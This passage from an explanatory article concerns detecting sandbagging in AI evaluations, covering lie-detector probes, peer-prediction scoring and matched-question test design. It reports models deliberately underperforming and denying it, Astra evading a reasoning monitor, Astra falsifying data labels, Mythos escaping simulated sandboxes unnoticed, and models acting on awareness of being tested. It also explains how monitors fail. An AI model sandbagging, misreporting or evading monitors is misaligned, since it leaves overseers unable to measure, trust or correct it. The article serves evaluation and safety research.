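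The detector seems to measure how likely a model is to keep lying more than whether it has already lied. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie again. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and miss one that had lied once and was then told to be truthful. One such instruction can also change many of the 48 answers together, so they are less independent than they appear.

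Even with a high AUC, an evaluator still has to choose a threshold between honest and dishonest scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their experiments would need a different threshold from the rest, and that setting it would require examples already labelled as true or false.

### "Did you lie?"

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested such detectors under harder conditions. One version used 50 unrelated questions. Another asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, but ignored the yes-or-no answer. It used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, while the model answered. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers.

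The researchers first told 31 models to lie about trivia, then trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One type, for example, deliberately did badly at maths in English but not in other languages. The hidden behaviour appeared in the reasoning these models wrote before answering, so the researchers had evidence that the denials were lies and not mistakes.

The scores below are the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The first column is for the same underlying models before the training:

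| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe during the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the original statement, with no follow-up | 0.85 | 0.52 |

If the first detector still wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest answers, a score of 0.65 would mean that it caught about 31 percent of the lies. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but the comparison favors this model because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

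Taking a model's own word is risky because it may falsely confess as well as falsely deny. Cooney and colleagues asked several models whether they had been trained to strategically underperform on certain evaluations. Cedar and Oak, the two sandbagging models from the auditing contest in the previous section, both said yes, but so did the ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model they were made from. Across 11 questions about sandbagging, that ordinary model falsely confessed three times and a smaller Llama model six times, while three models from other developers never did. A confession from Cedar or Oak was therefore weak evidence, and comparing it with the ordinary model's answers hardly strengthened it.

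Better training can make the probes much more accurate. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 150,000 conversations covering many kinds of falsehood. They tested the probes on eight models trained to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's readings for yes and no. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. A simpler method did about as well on average by comparing the probabilities the model itself gave to the two answers.

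Follow-up questions do not improve every detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that adding one helped or made no difference with Llama models but reduced accuracy with Qwen models.

The worst result in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test was an AUC of 0.63, for the model that sandbagged on maths. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers think that, without such a reminder, the model may not believe it has a hidden goal. They saw something similar in a model they had trained to lie, which secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers. It flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to free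 users, perhaps because the model took its denial to be true in those conversations.

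## What can sandbagging evaluations borrow from this theory?

Evaluators of AI systems can borrow the theory's batch design more easily than its payment rules. A payment rule deters lying only if the reporter wants the payment, and evaluators cannot assume this of a model they suspect of sandbagging. Matched questions, separate conversations, comparisons with peers and spot checks can help detect a lie whatever the model's goals are.

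### Does the model want the score?

Peer prediction assumes that a reporter cares only about its payment. A model under evaluation receives no money, and its parameters usually stay fixed during the test, so the score affects it only if somebody uses the score afterwards. A developer can train the model on its scores, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, or keep whichever version scores best. Either process can produce a model that tries to score well, but neither guarantees it.

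Suppose a model does value the score but also gains something when the evaluator records a "yes". In the yes/no example with an honest peer, the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays 0.195 per question for honesty and nothing for always saying yes. If the model gains g per question by always saying yes, the evaluator must multiply all the payments by more than g/0.195, or about 5.1g, to make honesty the better choice. The multiplier rises quickly if some of the possible peers also lie:

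| Possible peers | What the model loses per question by always saying yes | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.195 | 5.1g |
| Half honest, half always say yes | 0.0975 | 10.3g |
| A tenth honest, the rest always say yes | 0.0195 | 51g |
| All always say yes | 0 | No multiplier is enough |

A model's stake probably depends on one decision about the whole test, such as whether the developer releases it. Suppose a favourable decision is worth 100 to the model and the batch has 400 questions. If the model must say yes to everything to get that decision, g is only 0.25 and a multiplier of 1.3 is enough. But if it only has to push its score past a threshold, it can lie much less. It loses 0.43 on average each time it sees no and says yes, so if 40 such lies are enough, it loses about 17 in total and the multiplier must exceed 5.8. A larger batch therefore strengthens deterrence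 only if the model needs more lies to change the decision.

The evaluator also has no obvious way to measure g. A person might reveal how much a lie is worth to them by turning down a bribe, but a model that hides its abilities would have reason to hide its interests too.

Training on the scores can work even if the model has such an interest, because it changes the model's behaviour directly. Qiu and colleagues restored much of a deceptive model's accuracy this way. But training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, so if it never answers a sensitive question correctly, somebody must first show it a correct answer. The model might also learn to answer well only in situations that resemble training. A quota on answers doesn't help, because a model that wants to fail can meet it with wrong answers.

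### How far do the other assumptions hold?

The theory assumes that reporters make their mistakes independently. Copies of one model clearly don't, and even models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents a model from adjusting one answer to fit the others, and comparing models from different developers removes some of the shared training. The evaluator can check how much dependence remains by using questions with known answers. Suppose two models each get 30 percent of 400 four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same wrong answer about 12 times. Some excess is normal, because certain questions are hard for everyone and certain wrong options are tempting. But if they choose the same wrong answer 40 times, the evaluator should not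 count them as two independent reporters.

The questions in a capability test are rarely interchangeable, because they differ in difficulty and a model can easily distinguish a question about pathogens from one about plant cells. The evaluator can therefore group questions by subject and format, match them for difficulty and shuffle them within each group.

Deterring sandbagging conflicts with detecting it. To deter a model from treating sensitive questions differently, an evaluator wants those questions to look harmless. But detection relies on a difference in effort showing up in the scores, which requires that the model can tell the sensitive questions from the others.

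A question's subject is also a shared cue. Rewording the question cannot remove this cue, but the evaluator knows the subject and can compare answers among questions that share it.

Finally, a peer's answers must carry some information, and the most capable model may have no equally capable peer. Suppose the correct answers to a set of yes/no questions are evenly split and the model being tested is right 95 percent of the time. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, answering honestly earns it an average of 0.27 per question if its peer is right 80 percent of the time, but only 0.045 if the peer is right 55 percent of the time. Scoring it against an answer key instead would raise the average to 0.45. Capability tests usually have a key, so peers are more useful there for showing how hard the questions are than which answers are right.

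### A sample evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is hiding knowledge of hazardous biology. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 400 sensitive questions with known answers. Pair each with a harmless biology question in the same format that other models get right about equally often.
2. Give all 800 questions to four models from different developers.
3. Ask the suspect model each question in a new conversation, with the questions in random order and the answer options shuffled. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
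4. Calculate how much worse the model does on the sensitive questions, and compare this gap with the average gap for the four peers.
5. Compare the model's estimated ability on each group of questions with estimates from earlier tests.

The fourth step targets selective sandbagging and the fifth targets uniform sandbagging. Random order is worthwhile even in separate conversations, because any change the developer makes to the model halfway through the test will then affect both groups about equally.

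A large batch matters because sandbagging may lower the score only moderately. Suppose the model gets 80 percent of the harmless questions right and would do equally well on the sensitive ones, but holds back and gets 70 percent. With 40 questions in each group, the standard error of the difference is 9.6 percentage points, so the fall is about one standard error and could easily be chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error is 3.0 points and the fall is 3.3 standard errors. The chance of catching the model depends on how many false alarms the evaluator accepts:

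| Questions in each group | Fall in standard errors | Caught, with a 5% false-alarm rate | Caught, with a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 27% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 50% | 25% |
| 200 | 2.3 | 75% | 50% |
| 400 | 3.3 | 95% | 83% |

The stricter threshold matters if the evaluator runs several tests, such as checks of the gap between the groups, the change in ability, person-fit, letter frequencies and contradictions. If these five tests are independent and each wrongly flags 5 percent of honest models, at least one of them will wrongly flag 23 percent. If each test used the 10 percent rate that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used for person-fit, the total would be 41 percent. To keep the total near 5 percent, each test can wrongly flag only about 1 percent of honest models. With 400 questions, this lowers the main test's chance of catching the sandbagger from 95 to 83 percent.

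Alternatively, the evaluator can split the batch, search one half for any suspicious pattern, and test only that pattern on the other half. With 200 questions per group in the second half, the test has a 75 percent chance of confirming the ten-point fall at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Splitting is practical only because the original batch was large.

Asking more questions does not correct a mismatch in difficulty. If the sensitive questions are 3 points harder, an honest model will fail a test at the 5 percent level 27 percent of the time with 400 questions in each group and 95 percent of the time with 4,000. Subtracting the peers' gap removes this error if the extra difficulty affects all models alike. This loses little precision, since with four peers the ten-point fall is still about 3.0 standard errors. Models also differ in their strengths, and those differences average out with more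 peers but not with more questions.

Difficulty ratings depend on the pool of models used to estimate them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their pool in half and fitted the same statistical model to each half. On one benchmark, the 25 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones in the first half kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the second. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68 percent. An evaluator who picks questions using a handful of models should therefore check the ratings on other models.

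The fifth step requires an earlier record of the same model, but developers can change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues matched 13 of 14 distinct models to their earlier records using 500 answers from each online service. An evaluator could make a similar comparison using the harmless questions, because a selective sandbagger has no reason to change its answers to them.

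Some important tasks, such as judging whether a new experiment would work, have no answer key. The evaluator can score these by agreement with peers, after checking on questions with known answers that agreement rises with accuracy. But this method needs many more questions. Suppose the questions are yes/no, the peer is right 80 percent of the time, and the two models make their mistakes independently. If the tested model's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, its agreement with the peer falls only from 68 to 62 percent. With 400 questions in each group, the fall in agreement is 1.8 standard errors, compared with 3.3 for the fall in accuracy. The evaluator would need about 1,360 questions in each group for the fall in agreement to reach 3.3 standard errors.

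### Would the model notice?

A model can easily recognise four hundred multiple-choice questions about pathogens as a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

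Models can also act on a suspicion that they are being tested without writing it down. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, awareness of a test appeared to affect a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

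Separate conversations hide the size of the batch, and more realistic settings can make each question less conspicuous. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its employees' work, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these cases, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios, although the two settings differ in many ways. In the original work, which several models had done, the reasoning showed such awareness in 0.76 percent of cases. An evaluator could place sensitive and harmless questions inside such tasks, though writing 800 realistic tasks would take far more effort than writing 800 test questions.

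Comparing a model's performance on sensitive and harmless questions can reveal sandbagging even when the model recognises the test. If it holds back only on the sensitive questions, it creates the gap that the evaluator is looking for. The evaluator loses that evidence if the model also works out why the harmless questions are there and holds back on them equally.

### Would an honest model look guilty?

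A model can be weak in hazardous biology because its developer removed dangerous material from the training data or trained the model to forget it. The gap between groups would then be large even though the model answered honestly. Comparing the model with its peers would make it look more suspicious if their developers had not taken the same precautions.

The difference between missing and hidden ability is not always clear. Taylor and colleagues, whose auditors struggled to identify trained sandbaggers, point out that developers could create hidden underperformance by accident. A superficial attempt to remove knowledge may leave it recoverable, and training that discourages open refusals may teach a model to give poor answers instead. When deciding whether to release a model, whether someone could recover the ability probably matters more than whether the model intended to hide it.

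Further training on correct examples is therefore a sensible response to a suspicious gap, but the examples have to come from the same kind of task. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training models on tasks where they were not sandbagging failed to restore their performance on the tasks where they were. The auditors could use up to 16 examples from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. An evaluator testing the strongest model available would need human experts to write them.

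Peers may also underperform for the same reason as the suspect. Many developers train their models to avoid helping with weapons, so models from several companies might all score below their ability on sensitive questions. If the suspect's score falls by 10 points and the peers' scores fall by 8, subtracting leaves only 2 points. With 400 questions in each group and four peers, that is 0.6 standard errors.

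One remedy is to include as peers *helpful-only* models, which developers train to follow requests without the usual refusals. Another is to measure difficulty by human performance. According to OpenAI, 36 experts averaged 22.1 percent on a 322-question virology test. Because people and models find different things hard, human scores are a rougher guide to what a model should get right, but sandbagging by models can't affect those scores.

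### How developers test for sandbagging now

OpenAI and Anthropic have published sandbagging checks for two 2026 models, and these checks mostly examine what the model writes. *Sandbagging*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of 1,000 transcripts from capability tests. Of these, 403 came from the final model on tasks outside biology and 597 from a helpful-only version on biology tasks, where refusals are more likely to lower the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

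A reviewer of this kind can recognise a refusal or an implausible mistake, but a single wrong letter on a multiple-choice test gives it almost no evidence.

To account for refusals, OpenAI calculates a second score that counts each one as a success. On a test of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63.3 percent before this adjustment and 90.0 percent after it. Experts' most common answers were right 80 percent of the time, so the adjustment moved Astra from below the expert level to above it. The adjusted score is a cautious upper limit if a model holds back openly, but it doesn't account for a model that quietly chooses wrong answers.

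That test has only 60 questions. Two others in the same group have 108 and 322. Even with an equally large set of harmless questions for comparison, a fall from 80 to 70 percent would be about 1.3 standard errors on the 60-question test, 1.7 on the 108-question test and 3.0 on the 322-question test. An evaluator could combine related tests to get a larger batch, as long as each had its own matched questions.

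OpenAI also told Astra to sandbag and tested whether it could detect this. It used 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous knowledge, with three attempts at each. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, and the card gives the same figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One monitor then searched the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering, for signs of sandbagging. OpenAI counted a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it, and measured what share of these questions the monitor flagged.

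When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, this monitor still flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged questions but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. On a programming test with 50 tasks, it flagged none of Astra's sandbagged tasks. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, made little difference in this experiment.

The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice received the whole transcript except the instruction to sandbag. It flagged almost none of either model's sandbagged WMDP answers, even when the models were not told to hide the sandbagging. On the programming test, it flagged under half of Astra's sandbagged tasks when Astra was not told to hide it and 2.1 percent when it was. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

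These models sandbagged because OpenAI asked them to, and there is much less evidence that models do it unprompted. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) summarises a trends report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found no evidence of spontaneous sandbagging at that point. When AISI later tested Astra on simulated AI safety research, it found no unprompted sabotage.

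Apollo did find a related form of misreporting. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. A test of only 100 runs would probably have missed Astra's behaviour, since something that occurs in 0.17 percent of runs has only about a 16 percent chance of appearing in a test that size. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it did not like.

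### When the reasoning is harder to see

On December 2, 2026, AISI reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some had weakened faster than they expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), defines a system's monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch it.

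One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For models tested before it, the limit was about 6 minutes. AISI had earlier put Astra at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.6, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a different set of tasks, gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes.

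Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In AISI's tests for the system card, Astra followed instructions about the content or form of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This control weakened when the reasoning was long.

Monitors with access only to a model's actions also have trouble. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

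AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers also expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. Their experiments show that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase its control over what it writes.

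A model can sandbag on a multiple-choice test by recognising the right answer and choosing another, without long reasoning or a suspicious action. This makes the pattern of answers more valuable as evidence. The sandbagging instruction lowered Astra's WMDP score by 15.9 points. If a model had the same drop only on sensitive questions, and would otherwise have scored the same on 400 matched harmless ones, the gap would be 5.4 standard errors. The evaluator could detect it without reading the model's reasoning.

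A more cautious sandbagger, whose score fell only from 80 to 77 percent, would be much harder to catch. The evaluator would need about 4,100 questions in each group for that drop to equal 3.3 standard errors, and would have to match the groups far more accurately. Silent reasoning may also help a model imitate a weaker one, because it can judge, without writing anything down, which questions the weaker model would miss.
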